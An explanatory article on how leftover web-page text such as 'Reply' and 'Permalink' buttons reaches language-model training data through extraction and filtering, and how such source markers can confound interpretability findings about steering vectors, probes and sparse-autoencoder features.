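# Dataset artifacts mistaken for mechanisms in language models: how tokens from scraped web pages can look like controls on behaviour

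## What is a dataset artifact, and how can it be mistaken for a mechanism?

A dataset artifact is a pattern that comes from how someone collected or formatted the data rather than from what the data should show. Researchers studying language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, often look for the internal causes of a model's behaviour by comparing two collections of text. If the collections also differ in some incidental way, the comparison can capture that difference, and the researchers may then report it as part of how the model works.

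In a hypothetical experiment, a researcher looking for what makes a language model blunt collects a thousand blunt replies from an internet forum and a thousand polite paragraphs from an online encyclopaedia. The researcher runs both sets through the model, records the numbers it computes, and subtracts the encyclopaedia average from the forum average to get a direction. Adding this direction to the model's internal numbers while it writes makes its answers blunter, so the researcher calls it the bluntness direction. A colleague later notices that every forum text contains the words "Reply" and "Permalink", left over from the buttons under each post, and that no encyclopaedia text does. The direction might therefore represent "this is a forum page", and the model might turn blunt because forum posts in its training data tend to be blunt. The experiment so far can't distinguish this explanation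 from the researcher's.

### Tokens, layers and activations

A language model works on tokens, which are usually words or parts of words. Given the tokens so far, it computes a probability for every token that could come next. Software picks one, adds it to the text and repeats the process. During training, the model makes the same kind of prediction on an enormous amount of text, much of it from web pages, and its internal settings are adjusted to give the actual next token a higher probability. Training treats the text on a website's buttons the same way as the author's words. If "Permalink" regularly follows a date in the training text, predicting "Permalink" after a date reduces the model's error, just as predicting correct grammar does.

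A language model turns each token into a long list of numbers, then passes it through a stack of layers to make a prediction. Each layer adds to the numbers in this list, partly by drawing on the lists for earlier tokens. The list for one token at one layer is an activation. GPT-2 small, an old model that researchers still use for this kind of work, has 12 layers and activations of 768 numbers. *From Correlation to Cause* (Munigety, 2026) notes that recording activations at every layer and position is trivial, but nobody can reliably read their meaning as one reads a sentence.

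An activation is a list of numbers, so we can treat it as a point in a space with one dimension per entry. A direction in that space is another list of the same length. Adding it to an activation moves the activation in that direction. Multiplying the two lists entry by entry and summing the results gives a score for how far the activation already lies along the direction. Many researchers assume, as a working hypothesis, that a concept such as bluntness corresponds to a single direction. In their survey of the field, *Understanding AI from the Inside*, Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) regard this as a useful approximation that holds in some settings and fails in others.

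### Four tools

A probe is a simple classifier that predicts a label, such as "blunt" or "polite", from an activation. In *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025) trained probes on 113 yes-or-no tasks, such as predicting whether a headline ran on the front page, using the activation at the last token of each text. A probe doesn't change the model, and the only evidence it provides is how well it predicts labels for texts outside its training set.

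A steering vector is a direction that someone adds to a model's activations, at a chosen strength, to change the text the model is writing. To compute one, researchers usually take a contrast set, meaning two groups of texts chosen to differ in one property, and subtract the mean activation of one group from the mean of the other.

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a separate network that learns to rewrite activations as combinations of a few directions, called features, from a very large dictionary. The dictionaries that Kantamneni and colleagues used held from about 16,000 to a million features. For each activation, the SAE returns a list of feature strengths, nearly all of them zero. Features come without names, so a person or another language model reads the texts on which a feature is most active and writes a label, which can only be as accurate as that reading.

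An ablation removes a direction, or the contribution of a model component, from an activation so that the experimenter can see how the output changes. If the behaviour fades, the removed part was contributing to it. Barez and colleagues recommend comparing the result with the removal of random parts of the same size, which is sensible because almost any kind of damage can make a model worse. They also warn against concluding much from an unchanged output, because the model may hold the same information somewhere else.

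### Artifacts, confounders and mechanisms

In the forum example, "Reply" and "Permalink" are page chrome, meaning text that belongs to the website rather than to the article or post. Menus and cookie notices are also page chrome. Page chrome is one kind of source marker, which is any token or string that reveals which site or dataset a text came from. Other source markers include web addresses, usernames, and templates that open every entry with the same words.

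The dataset artifact is that, across the whole collection, all the blunt texts carry these markers and none of the polite ones do. There is nothing wrong with a single forum reply that has "Permalink" under it. The markers are also a confounder, because they vary with bluntness and could explain the result on their own.

The two groups in a contrast set can differ in many ways besides the intended one. *AutoLexSteer* (2026), which presents a method for building such sets automatically, lists length, syntax, shared vocabulary, answer format and task framing as common confounders. Some confounders are harder to spot than a stray button label. *Evaluating the Semantic Specificity of Representation Steering in Language Models* (2026) examines steering vectors that contrast the problems a model got right with the problems it got wrong, on a task where the model decides whether one sentence entails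 or contradicts another. If the wrong answers fall mostly in one class, the vector captures a preference for one answer label, but it can still look like a vector for better reasoning.

A mechanism is the internal variable or process by which a model produces a behaviour in ordinary use. The definition specifies ordinary use because an intervention can cause a behaviour without showing how the model normally produces it, just as pushing a car moves it without showing how the engine works.

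### Three claims about one direction

The researcher with the bluntness direction could be making any of these claims:

- The direction distinguishes the forum texts from the encyclopaedia texts.
- Pushing activations along the direction changes what the model writes.
- The model ordinarily uses the direction to produce bluntness.

It is easy to slide down the list without noticing, and each step needs its own evidence.

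Distinguishing the texts is easy. *COMPASS* (2026), a study of where to intervene on a model's reasoning, notes that a difference of means can be computed for any part of the model, whether or not that part affects the output. Good separation also doesn't show which property of the texts produces it. *Probing the Probes* (2025) calls a feature spuriously correlated with a concept if it predicts the concept without being causally necessary for it, and reports that highly accurate probes often rely heavily on such features. A probe on the forum data could score perfectly by detecting "Permalink", without any information about tone. SAE features have the same weakness. For the simple task of detecting the phrase "living room" in a sentence, Kantamneni and colleagues took the eight features that differed most between the two classes, and one of them was labelled "objects and materials related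 to scientific experiments".

A direction can also distinguish texts very well but have no effect when someone intervenes on it. *Representation Without Control* (2026) describes such a signal in Google's Gemma models. The signal tracked whether a gain or loss in the prompt was final or still only on paper, even on prompts unlike those used to find it. Yet the matching direction did not reliably control the model's choices about risk. *Causality ≠ Decodability, and Vice Versa* (2025) reports both this mismatch and its reverse in image models that count objects. In the final layer, probes could read the count from the tokens for the objects, but swapping those tokens' activations did not affect the answer. In the middle layers, swapping them flipped the answer, though probes recovered little of the count.

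Still, it is understandable that people treat separation as a sign of influence, because the two tend to go together. In *Signatures of Steerability in Activation Space of Language Models*, Bhattarai and Alhanai (2026) found that simple measures of how well two groups separate correlate strongly with how well the resulting vector steers, even after controlling for layer and dataset. This helps in finding a vector that works, but it doesn't protect against a confounder. Texts that differ in both bluntness and page chrome will probably separate better than texts that differ in bluntness alone, so the contaminated contrast set could look like the better one.

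The gap between what can change a model's output and what the model ordinarily uses is harder to see. The most direct evidence comes from *When Does Activation Steering Change What a Model Computes From?* (Shih, Winnicki and Darve, 2026), which studied function vectors, a common type of steering vector that averages activations from prompts demonstrating a task. The paper tested two models, Qwen on turning present tense into past and Llama on turning English into Spanish. Each prompt had a twin with the example answers shuffled, so that the examples no longer demonstrated the task. Comparing the twins showed how far the model's own activation at the layer in question moves when the prompt does demonstrate the task.

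The steering vectors that worked were 77 times the size of that natural change in Qwen and 26 times in Llama. At full size, they achieved 54% (Qwen) and 82% (Llama) of the effect of copying in the activations from the proper prompt at that layer and every later one. At natural size, they achieved less than 2%, and copying in the proper activation at that layer alone also had almost no effect. So the vectors did change the answers, but by moving the activations much further than the model typically does at that layer. In Qwen, three other structured directions of equal size worked at least as well, so the effect did not require that particular direction.

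These figures cover one task and one layer per model, and Shih and colleagues picked settings where steering was strong, so the ratios may not hold elsewhere. The paper also reports a positive case, in which an edit did reach something the model was using. They trained a model to write down the state of a puzzle after each move, then altered the internal value of one written state without changing the printed token. The model applied the next move to the altered value in 80% of cases in one version of the puzzle and 91% in another, against about 2% for random edits of the same kind. When they changed the next move, the result changed to match. This shows that a later step used the edited value, which is stronger evidence than a change in the answer alone.

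A direction can also contribute to a behaviour without being necessary for it, so the behaviour may survive when the direction is ablated. In *Steering the Language Axis* (2026), adding one direction reliably switched the language a model wrote in, while removing it sometimes had a strong effect but never completely erased the model's representation of which language it was using. Munigety found fifteen SAE features in GPT-2 small that responded strongly to particular people's names, in a task where the model must work out which of two people received something. Ablating a feature weakened the model's preference for the matching name, but the model was still right on 98% of prompts when all fifteen were ablated at once.

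The experiment never examined the bluntness direction when the model is blunt to someone in a chat that contains no forum text, so it did not test the claim about ordinary use. The model quite possibly uses the direction for source inference, its implicit estimate of what kind of document it is continuing. In that case, the researcher would have found a real internal variable but given it the wrong name. Barez and colleagues accept successful steering as evidence of causal influence but not, on its own, as an explanation of the behaviour. For both probes and steering vectors, they recommend searching for confounding factors in the texts used to derive them.

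### The horse photographs

The problem is older than today's language models. In the best-known case, *Unmasking Clever Hans Predictors and Assessing What Machines Really Learn* (Lapuschkin, Wäldchen and colleagues, 2019) examined an image classifier of an already dated type, trained on a standard benchmark of 9,963 photographs. Its average precision on horses was 80.45%, against 81.60% for a deep neural network, so the scores gave no cause for suspicion. The paper then traced which pixels each decision relied on. The neural network relied on the horse and rider, while the older classifier relied mostly on the lower left corner of the picture, where there was a source tag. About a fifth of the horse photographs carried the tag, and they all came from the same horse-themed online collection. The benchmark's images came from an automatic crawl of the photo site Flickr, according to *Towards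 Explainable Artificial Intelligence* (2019). The classifier no longer detected a horse when the tag was edited out of a horse picture, and it detected one when the tag was pasted onto a picture of a sports car. For many of the other horse pictures, it relied on the hurdles. Clever Hans was a horse that seemed to understand human language but was responding to the facial expressions of the people asking the questions, as *Navigating Shortcuts, Spurious Correlations, and Confounders* (2024) recounts.

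Text datasets have artifacts too. *Annotation Artifacts in Natural Language Inference Data* (Gururangan, Swayamdipta and colleagues, 2018) examined sentence pairs labelled by whether the second sentence followed from the first, contradicted it or did neither. In one large dataset, a simple classifier that saw only the second sentence chose the right label 67% of the time, compared with 34% for always guessing the most common label. Crowd workers had written the second sentences, and words such as "nobody" and "never" often indicated a contradiction. Such artifacts have been hard to eliminate. *Hypothesis-only Biases in Large Language Model-Elicited Natural Language Inference* (2024) found them in datasets written by language models, and *Product-of-Experts Training Reduces Dataset Artifacts in Natural Language Inference* (2026) addresses the same problem through training.

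The horse classifier learned to use the source tag in its training photographs, so the artifact became part of its mechanism. The mistake was to think that this mechanism recognised horses. In the forum example, the artifact is in the researcher's contrast set, so it affects the direction regardless of what the model does with it. The model could have learned something from "Reply" and "Permalink" only if those words were left in when the page was turned into training text.

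## How do navigation labels and forum markers reach a language model?

A car forum page about squealing brakes might have a menu at the top, followed by a trail of links reading "Home > Cars > Repairs". Each post comes with a username, a time, an upvote count, and the words "Reply" and "Permalink", and there is a cookie notice at the bottom of the page. To turn pages like this into training text, developers crawl the web, extract the text, filter it for quality, remove duplicates and tokenise what is left. Most of this surrounding text is removed in the process, but some gets through. How much depends on choices that developers often made for other reasons, such as speed.

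### From crawl to plain text

Many corpora, the huge text collections that models train on, start from Common Crawl, a non-profit's public archive of web pages. *Blu-WERP (Web Extraction and Refinement Pipeline)* (2025) describes the archive's two main formats. WARC files contain the full HTML, the code a browser uses to draw a page, so they keep everything on a forum page. WET files contain plain text from a basic pass over the HTML, which can leave in a lot of boilerplate, meaning navigation labels and other text outside the main content.

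C4, an early and widely used corpus, took its text directly from the WET files. Most newer corpora go back to the HTML and run an extractor, a program that tries to keep the main content and drop the rest. *Beyond a Single Extractor* (Li, Gardner and colleagues, 2026) reports that FineWeb and RefinedWeb use Trafilatura, DCLM uses Resiliparse, and Nemotron-CC uses jusText. All three extractors use hand-written rules. jusText, for example, cuts the page into blocks and classifies each one by its length, its share of link text and its share of very common words such as "the". A lone "Reply" button is short, consists of link text and contains no very common words, all of which count against keeping it.

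Forums are difficult for extractors, which often recognise boilerplate by the names that web designers give to parts of a page. Many extractors drop parts named "comment" because on a news site these usually hold readers' remarks below the article, but on a forum the parts with such names are the posts.

Foley (2026), in *WCXB*, tested 13 extractors on 1,497 pages by comparing their output with reference texts that a language model drafted and a person reviewed. The score, F1, runs from 0 to 1 and falls when an extractor drops words it should keep or leaves in words it should remove. Foley also chose short snippets of boilerplate from the pages and counted how many appeared in the output.

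| Extractor | Used for | F1 on articles | F1 on forums | Boilerplate snippets let through (all page types) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trafilatura | FineWeb, RefinedWeb | 0.924 | 0.575 | 6.6% |
| Resiliparse | DCLM | 0.871 | 0.758 | 22.8% |
| MinerU-HTML | AICC | 0.928 | 0.794 | not reported |

Resiliparse is much better than Trafilatura at keeping forum posts, but it also keeps more than three times as much boilerplate. A corpus that includes more forum text may therefore also include many button labels. This pattern is likely but has not been measured, because the test had only 113 forum pages and no separate snippet count for them.

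MinerU-HTML replaces the rules with a small language model that labels each block of a page "main" or "other". Ma, Qiu and colleagues (2025) report in *AICC* that it scored 81.82% on their own benchmark of 7,887 pages, compared with 63.58% for Trafilatura. Running a model on every page would take too much compute, so they grouped pages by template. About 300 billion pages fell into roughly 1.2 billion groups, and the model had to process only one page from each.

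If an extractor misses the "Permalink" button on one thread, it will probably miss it on every thread from that site, because the site's template puts the same HTML around the button each time. The leftover label is therefore a regular sign of where the text came from, rather than random noise.

Developers have had little reason to worry about how text is extracted from web pages, because it barely affects scores on the usual benchmarks. Li and colleagues swapped extractors within one pipeline and found differences on standard language tasks that were probably within the noise of single training runs. Freeburg (2026) recounts in *The Announcement Carries the Cue* that the DCLM team chose between Trafilatura and Resiliparse on speed. Benchmark scores were equally good with either, but Resiliparse ran eight times as fast. The team's paper also mentions that Resiliparse keeps about 10% more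 text. Ma and colleagues did improve scores with better extraction, but only by an average of 1.08 percentage points over 13 benchmarks.

The choice of extractor also affects which pages get into the corpus. Li and colleagues passed the output of Resiliparse, Trafilatura and jusText through the same later filters, and only 39% of the pages that survived with at least one extractor survived with more than one. Our forum thread could easily be in one corpus and missing from another.

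### Filters and duplicates

The next step removes text that looks like rubbish. C4 kept only lines that end in a punctuation mark such as a full stop. On the forum page, this rule deletes the menu, the usernames, "Reply" and "Permalink", but also every heading. Freeburg notes that the team behind The Pile, a later corpus, called the rule "too aggressive".

Other pipelines delete particular kinds of line. *FLUX* (2026) lists rules that remove single-word lines, link trails, cookie notices, lines with only a date, counts of likes or upvotes, and short lines containing phrases such as "Read more". These would clean up most of the forum page. But if the extractor has run the buttons together as "Reply Permalink Report", the line has three words and stays in unless the phrase list includes one of those labels. "Posted by maria_k 3 hours ago" doesn't match any of the published patterns either.

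One FineWeb filter drops an entire page if at least 67% of its lines are shorter than 30 characters. If a forum thread has enough long posts to pass, the filter keeps its short lines too.

Removing duplicates can still leave behind text that appears on millions of pages, such as headers and footers. *Olmo 3* (2025), the technical report on an open model from the Allen Institute for AI, says the developers started with 252.6 billion documents extracted with Resiliparse. Heuristic filters removed 84.6% of them. Of the rest, 67% were exact copies of other documents. The developers then removed another 23% as near-copies, often pages that differed only in headers or footers. They kept the most recent page from each group, so its header and footer could stay too.

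A last stage searched documents for repeated passages and removed 14% of all the text. It deleted only passages of at least 500 bytes (roughly 80 English words) and short strings caught between two such passages, and it kept at least one copy of each. This works well on a long cookie notice, but "Permalink" is nine bytes, so it survives when it is between two posts that appear nowhere else.

### What is left over

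*FinerWeb-10BT* (Henriksson, Tarkka and Ginter, 2025) provides the best count of the page elements left over in filtered web text. GPT-4o mini labelled 328,472 lines from 20,000 FineWeb documents that had already been extracted and filtered. After some manual correction, 86.24% of the lines were labelled "clean". Navigation and interface elements made up 1.01%, technical specifications and metadata 1.00%, contact and identification details 1.19%, and legal text 0.91%. Two people checked 726 of the lines, and their agreement with the labels averaged 0.70 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect.

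One per cent amounts to 3,327 navigation lines, or one for every six documents. At that rate, the 15 million documents in the FineWeb sample would contain about 2.5 million such lines, and the full corpus is some 1,500 times larger. FineWeb extracts text with Trafilatura, so corpora built with Resiliparse may well contain more. These labels enter the training text unintentionally, unlike the page URLs that some developers add deliberately.

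Conversion tools can also add source markers that were never on the page. Freeburg describes how a script converted Books3, a collection of e-books that made up 12.07% of The Pile, from HTML to Markdown, a notation that puts a "#" before each heading. The script used the converter's default settings, so a large share of the books in open training data got Markdown headings. The developers of Llama 3, by contrast, removed Markdown because they found it harmed performance.

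Freeburg compared how much markup corpora contain by cutting documents into stretches of 8,192 tokens and counting those with no markup for headings, lists, dividing lines or quotations. The share was 88.9% in C4 and 15.3% in a set of PDFs that a vision model had converted for Olmo 3's training corpus. Documents shorter than one stretch were excluded, so the C4 figure describes only its unusually long pages. According to Freeburg, no dataset's documentation reports this kind of information.

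### Web pages in GPT-2's vocabulary

The last step turns text into tokens, and scraped pages have left traces in the vocabulary that anyone can look up. GPT-2, which OpenAI released in 2019, has a vocabulary of about 50,000 tokens built by byte-pair encoding. This method starts with single bytes, which for plain English means single characters. It finds the pair of neighbouring units that occurs most often in a sample of text, adds the joined pair to the vocabulary, and repeats. Common words quickly become single tokens, and so does any other string that occurs often enough, whether or not it means anything.

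In early 2023, people testing GPT-2 and GPT-3 noticed that the models behaved oddly on certain tokens, such as failing to repeat them when asked. These became known as glitch tokens, and many turned out to be incidental text from websites. "BuyableInstoreAndOnline" is a field in an online shop's product data. "TheNitromeFan" and "SolidGoldMagikarp" are usernames from r/counting, a Reddit forum where people count upwards together, and both appeared on its chart of the most prolific counters.

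GPT-2 numbers its tokens in the order in which the procedure created them, so the numbers show how a string was assembled. The online post *A New Class of Glitch Tokens* gives this sequence:

- 40219: "oreAnd"
- 40240: "oreAndOnline"
- 40241: "InstoreAndOnline"
- 40242: "BuyableInstoreAndOnline"

The last three have consecutive numbers, which suggests that the shorter strings hardly ever occurred outside the longest one. "oreAnd" came a little earlier, probably because it also occurs in programming names such as "IgnoreAndReturn". The post lists how often these tokens occur in OpenWebText, a public recreation of GPT-2's training data. The full shop field has a frequency of 1, and the two strings just before it have 0. The zeros are expected because once the longest token exists, the software uses it and the intermediate ones never reach the model. Some glitch tokens don't come from website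 interface text. For example, " practition" is left over from building the token " practitioner".

Some of these origins are much better established than others. One token is a garbled run of 64 accented letters, and all 9,468 of its occurrences in OpenWebText come from archive.org, so that site is probably its source. "largeDownload" is common on academic journal pages. A plausible but unconfirmed explanation is that the links "View large" and "Download slide" sit next to each other under a figure and a script removed the space between them. The post's theory for why "SolidGoldMagikarp" has a much higher number than "GoldMagikarp" is that Reddit shows a username twice above each post, once with "u/" in front, and the two forms split into tokens differently. Nobody has found a source for the token "?????-".

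The reason these tokens cause glitches is also disputed. An early hypothesis was that OpenAI built the vocabulary from text that it later left out of training, so the model rarely or never saw the tokens in use. The post's author doubts that this explains most of them.

This applies only to older models, since newer ones have different vocabularies, but it shows that interface text from web pages was once common enough in OpenAI's data to get its own tokens. A label can also affect a model without having its own token, because a model can learn a sequence of several tokens just as it learns a phrase.

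### What a trained model retains

A corpus has recognisable patterns even when people can't see any leftover page text. Mansour and Heckel (2024), in *Measuring Fingerprints of Web-filtered Text Datasets and Fingerprint Propagation Through Training*, trained a small language model to identify which corpus a passage came from. It was right 74.8% of the time when choosing between C4, FineWeb and RefinedWeb, compared with 33.3% for random guessing. On C4 and FineWeb alone, it reached about 87%, while two machine learning researchers averaged 63% on the same task.

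Formatting explains a good part of this. When Mansour and Heckel removed line breaks, list markers and extra spaces, classification accuracy on C4 and FineWeb fell to 72.4%. A classifier given only word frequencies still reached 63.45%, so the corpora also differ in vocabulary. DCLM is especially easy to identify because its text extractor, Resiliparse, very often puts line breaks between sentences. Deleting every "Reply" and "Permalink" from a contrast set built from two corpora may therefore not be enough to hide which corpus each text came from.

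Models reproduce patterns specific to the corpus they were trained on. Mansour and Heckel generated passages from a single starting token with three models, each trained on a different corpus (RefinedWeb, DCLM or FineWeb-Edu, a selection of educational pages). A classifier trained only on the original corpora matched the passages to the right corpus 89.15% of the time, close to its 89.76% accuracy on real text. Topic probably helped, since FineWeb-Edu is full of science and teaching material, so the figure doesn't isolate the effect of formatting or of page elements such as menus.

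More direct evidence that models represent page chrome comes from SAE features. Marcílio-Jr and Eler (2026), in *Navigating the Concept Space of Language Models*, built a tool called Concept Explorer for browsing them and tried it on SmolLM2, a small open model. They worked with 36,864 features from one layer. The descriptions in their catalogue include several that fit page chrome:

- Feature 16455 responds to bullets, arrows and section labels that mark menus or navigation.
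- Feature 6501 responds to symbols and short header words, such as "metadata", that introduce menus and lists.
- Feature 16265 responds to website navigation labels and link text in scraped pages.

The exact wording of the feature descriptions is unreliable. GPT5-mini wrote each description after reading only the 16 contexts in which the feature was most active, so a feature that also responds more weakly to quite different text could get the same label. The prompt also marked the active token in each context with double angle brackets, which GPT5-mini often mistook for part of the text. Most features in the paper's "Markers" group, including feature 16265, have descriptions about words in double angle brackets. The description of feature 19336 says the brackets disguise the dots in web addresses. That description is probably itself a dataset artifact, and the feature probably responds to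 the dots.

SmolLM2 probably represents menus and section labels in some form, since so many of its features have similar descriptions. However, Marcílio-Jr and Eler didn't test whether changing those features affects the output.

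## Why does a source marker change what a model writes?

Training pushes models to infer a text's source because doing so usually improves their predictions. A forum thread, a recipe and a court judgment continue in very different ways, and a leftover label or navigation menu is often an early clue to which of them the text is. SmolLM2 seems to have features for navigation menus, but having such features doesn't by itself mean that a menu affects what a model writes further down the page.

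### A weighted sum over sources

Castillo, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Steerable by Design*, explain the idea with a corpus from just two sites, Wikipedia and Reddit. In ordinary training, the model sees the text but no label for the site, so it has to infer the site from the tokens so far. Its prediction is then a weighted sum:

$$P(\text{next token} \mid \text{text}) = \sum_{\text{source}} P(\text{next token} \mid \text{text}, \text{source}) \times P(\text{source} \mid \text{text})$$

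The formula takes the prediction that would be right for each source and weights it by the probability that the text came from that source, given the text so far. For example, "lol" is a fairly likely next token on Reddit but very unlikely on Wikipedia. A few sentences that sound like Reddit can raise Reddit's weight, and the model may then slip into what Castillo and colleagues call "Reddit mode".

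Applied to the training data, the formula is a rule of probability and holds however we divide the data into sources. A model that predicts the data well must therefore behave roughly as if it were weighing up the sources, but it need not contain a separate variable for the source. Castillo and colleagues present the two-site corpus as a simplified illustration rather than a measurement of a real model.

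Xie, Raghunathan and colleagues had already argued in *An Explanation of In-context Learning as Implicit Bayesian Inference* (2021) that a model has to infer a hidden concept behind the whole document in order to continue it coherently. They used this to explain how a model can pick up a task from a few examples in its prompt, by inferring the concept the examples share. Their proof covers artificial data in which each document follows one of several hidden statistical processes. *Belief Dynamics Reveal the Dual Nature of In-Context Learning and Activation Steering* (2025) aims to explain both prompting and activation steering with one Bayesian model.

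### A worked example

Suppose forums make up 10% of the training documents. The word "Permalink" appears in half of the forum documents and 1% of the others, so it is 50 times as likely to appear in a forum document. Suppose also that 4% of forum replies contain an insult, compared with 0.1% of other texts. These numbers are invented for illustration.

Before the model has seen any text, the probability that a document comes from a forum is 10%. The expected insult rate is therefore 10% of the forum rate (4%) plus 90% of the rate elsewhere (0.1%), or 0.49%. Now suppose the word "Permalink" appears. Of every 1,000 documents, 100 come from forums, and 50 of those contain the word, as do 9 of the other 900. Since 50 of the 59 documents with "Permalink" come from forums, the probability of a forum rises to about 85%. The expected insult rate becomes 85% of 4% plus 15% of 0.1%, or about 3.4%.

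One word has made insults seven times as likely, although the word isn't rude and nothing in the calculation could be called hostility. The word has changed only the probability that the text is a forum reply. Forum replies are as rude as before, and so are other texts.

How much the marker matters depends on the text before it:

| What the earlier text suggests | Probability of a forum, before and after "Permalink" | Expected insult rate, before and after |
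|---|---|---|
| Nothing either way | 10% → 85% | 0.49% → 3.4% |
| Almost certainly not a forum | 0.1% → 4.8% | 0.10% → 0.29% |
| Very probably a forum | 90% → 99.8% | 3.6% → 4.0% |

The marker has the largest effect when the source is still uncertain, as in a short prompt or at the top of a page. However many forum markers appear, inferring the source can't by itself raise the rate of insults above 4%, the rate on forums.

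The example assumes that "Permalink" affects insults only by changing the weights. On the real web, forums that print the word may be ruder or politer than forums that don't. If so, the relevant source is forums that print the word rather than all forums, but the calculation has the same form.

### Models trained with the source as a label

A direct way to check that source information changes a model's output is to vary the source and keep the prompt the same. Keskar, McCann and colleagues did this in *CTRL* (2019), with an early model of 1.63 billion parameters (the internal settings that training adjusts). They started each training sequence with a code for its source, such as "Wikipedia", "Books" or "Horror". The trained model then continued the same opening words differently depending on the code. After "A knife", it wrote about screams and a spider when the code was "Horror", and about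 a satisfied customer, with a rating of 4.0, when the code was "Reviews".

Even a small piece of a template could change what the model wrote. After the "Reviews" code, adding "Rating: 5.0" produced praise for a hair product, while "Rating: 1.0" produced a review calling a purchase "a complete waste of money". Someone who saw only these two texts could easily mistake the number for a control on the tone of the model's writing.

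In one part of the corpus, each document began with its web address, and users could later prompt the model with invented addresses. An invented CNN address about a US president meeting the British prime minister produced an article about Bush and Blair when it contained the year 2007, Obama and Cameron for 2014, and Trump and May for 2018. Some of the output also included text from the website's interface. The 2014 and 2018 articles opened with "JUST WATCHED", a label from CNN's video player, and a made-up page about George Clooney included an invitation to chat on Facebook Messenger. The model had learned that CNN's address and interface text go together. By the mixture formula, the interface text should also make CNN a more likely source.

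Keskar and colleagues worked backwards from text to source by computing a sentence's probability under each code and ranking the codes, assuming that all sources were equally common beforehand. The sentence "My landlord is suing me for unpaid rent." best matched Reddit forums on legal advice, personal finance and frugality. Small changes to the text could change the ranking. For "Global warming is a lie." the top three included Reddit's conspiracy forum. Without the full stop, that forum dropped out of the top three and a forum for simple explanations came first.

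These are individual samples from a model that Keskar and colleagues built to respond to codes. They show how source information can affect what a model writes, but not how large the effect is in an ordinary model.

### Web addresses for most of training

*Metadata Conditioning Accelerates Language Model Pre-training* (Gao, Wettig and colleagues, 2025) makes that comparison. Metadata is information about a document, such as its web address or date. In the paper's method, MeCo, every document in the first 90% of training begins with a line such as "URL: en.wikipedia.org", which the model can use but doesn't have to predict. In the last 10%, the documents have no addresses, so that the model also learns to work without them.

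The last stage was necessary because a model that trained with addresses throughout came to depend on them. The main models had 1.6 billion parameters and trained on 160 billion tokens from DCLM. On ten benchmark tasks without addresses, the ordinary model averaged 55.7%, MeCo averaged 56.7%, and the model that trained with addresses throughout averaged 50.3%.

Gao and colleagues then put different addresses in front of multiple-choice questions, without any worked examples in the prompt. The MeCo model scored as follows:

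| Address before the question | CommonsenseQA | OpenBookQA | ARC-Easy | ARC-Challenge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 54.7% | 48.4% | 69.6% | 43.2% |
| factmonster.com, a trivia site | 60.9% | 52.4% | 70.7% | 45.7% |
| boards.4chan.org, a forum known for offensive posts | 53.6% | 47.8% | 66.7% | 41.1% |

On CommonsenseQA, which tests everyday knowledge, the model scored 7.3 points higher when the source marker named the trivia site than when it named 4chan. The same model answered the same questions, so its accuracy depended partly on what kind of page the question seemed to be on. Gao and colleagues used about 1,000 questions per task, so the 1.1-point drop with 4chan could be noise, but the 6.2-point gain with the trivia site probably isn't.

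Gao and colleagues also sampled 4,096 short texts from each model, MeCo and the ordinary one, and scored them with a toxicity classifier. Starting with en.wikipedia.org made the texts less toxic on average in both models, with a stronger effect in MeCo. The ordinary model's result is more relevant to leftover page text, because its training data had no addresses added at the top of documents and contained them only where they happened to occur in web text, as with "Permalink". However, the comparison was with no opening text, so part of the drop in toxicity could come from starting with any web address.

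Addresses hardly affected the ordinary model's benchmark scores. With an invented address to suit each task, such as www.factquizmaster.com, its average rose from 55.7% to 55.8%, while MeCo's rose from 56.7% to 57.2%. There are at least two possible reasons why an address changed toxicity but hardly changed scores. The ordinary model had never seen the invented sites, whereas Wikipedia's address is all over the web. The benchmark prompts also contained five worked examples, which already showed what kind of text would follow, just as "Permalink" did little in the forum example once the earlier text had made the source clear. These experiments can't separate the two explanations.

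The label doesn't have to be readable to help. In another version, Gao and colleagues replaced each site's address with a random string such as "7dsjuj3a-olp0", and the average score was still 56.7%. When they kept only the ending, such as "org", it fell to 56.2%. They conclude that the benefit comes from grouping documents together, which a meaningless string does as well as a real name. This experiment measured benchmark scores, so it doesn't show whether a random string would also steer the output. It probably would, because a string like "permalink" doesn't need a rude meaning, or any meaning, to be evidence for a source of rude text, as long as the two are consistently linked.

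Real sites each make up a much smaller share of the documents than the 10% in the forum example. The most common site in DCLM, en.wikipedia.org, accounts for 0.256%. A marker would have to be about 390 times as likely there as elsewhere to raise the probability of Wikipedia to one half. The site's own address could well be that distinctive. A "Reply" button can't identify a single site, but it can indicate that a page comes from a forum, and forums together have far more documents than any one site.

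### What a model learns without labels

When a label gives the source of a text, a model has less to infer from the text itself. Higuchi, Nishikawa and colleagues (2025), in *When Does Metadata Conditioning (NOT) Work for Language Model Pre-Training*, tested this on artificial languages, where they knew the true source of every sequence. Each sequence came from one of 32 grammars, which differed in five choices, each between two sets of rules. They trained some models without labels and others with labels for one, three or all five choices on half of the training sequences. In the main tests, they gave no model any labels.

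One test gave each model the start of a sequence and checked whether it could complete it grammatically:

| Labels in training | 5-token prompt | 10-token prompt | 25-token prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 81% | 83% | 82% |
| One | 80% | 82% | 88% |
| Three | 7% | 88% | 88% |
| Five | 0% | 74% | 83% |

Given five tokens, the models trained with three or five labels were almost useless. Given 25, they did as well as the models without labels or slightly better. Probes of the models' activations suggest why. After five tokens, the probes recovered the grammar barely better than chance from the models trained with three or five labels, but did much better on the models without labels. Most of this gap disappeared after 50 to 100 tokens. The average prediction error was nearly the same for all the models, so the usual measure of training progress would not have shown the difference.

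Higuchi and colleagues explain the results with the same kind of weighted sum. Labels help a model learn what each source is like, but make it worse at inferring which source a text comes from. Ordinary language models train without such labels, so they have to learn to infer the source from the text itself. If the finding carries over from small artificial languages to the web, ordinary models should be good at inferring a source from a few tokens, and leftover page text would be some of the best evidence for it.

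### Which labels work, and where

A label can steer a model well on real web text without speeding up its training. Fan, Sabolčec and Jaggi (2025), in *URLs Help, Topics Guide*, trained models of 1.5 billion parameters on 100 billion tokens with three kinds of label: the full web address, a score for educational quality, and a tag for topic and format. Only the address sped up training. When the prompt included five worked examples, the model trained with addresses needed only 60 billion tokens to match the ordinary model's final score. Without examples, the two models' final scores were almost the same, at 46.9% and 46.7%, which fits the finding that short prompts don't benefit. Fan and colleagues could not reproduce MeCo's gains, possibly because they used different data and a different test suite, so the size of the training benefit remains uncertain.

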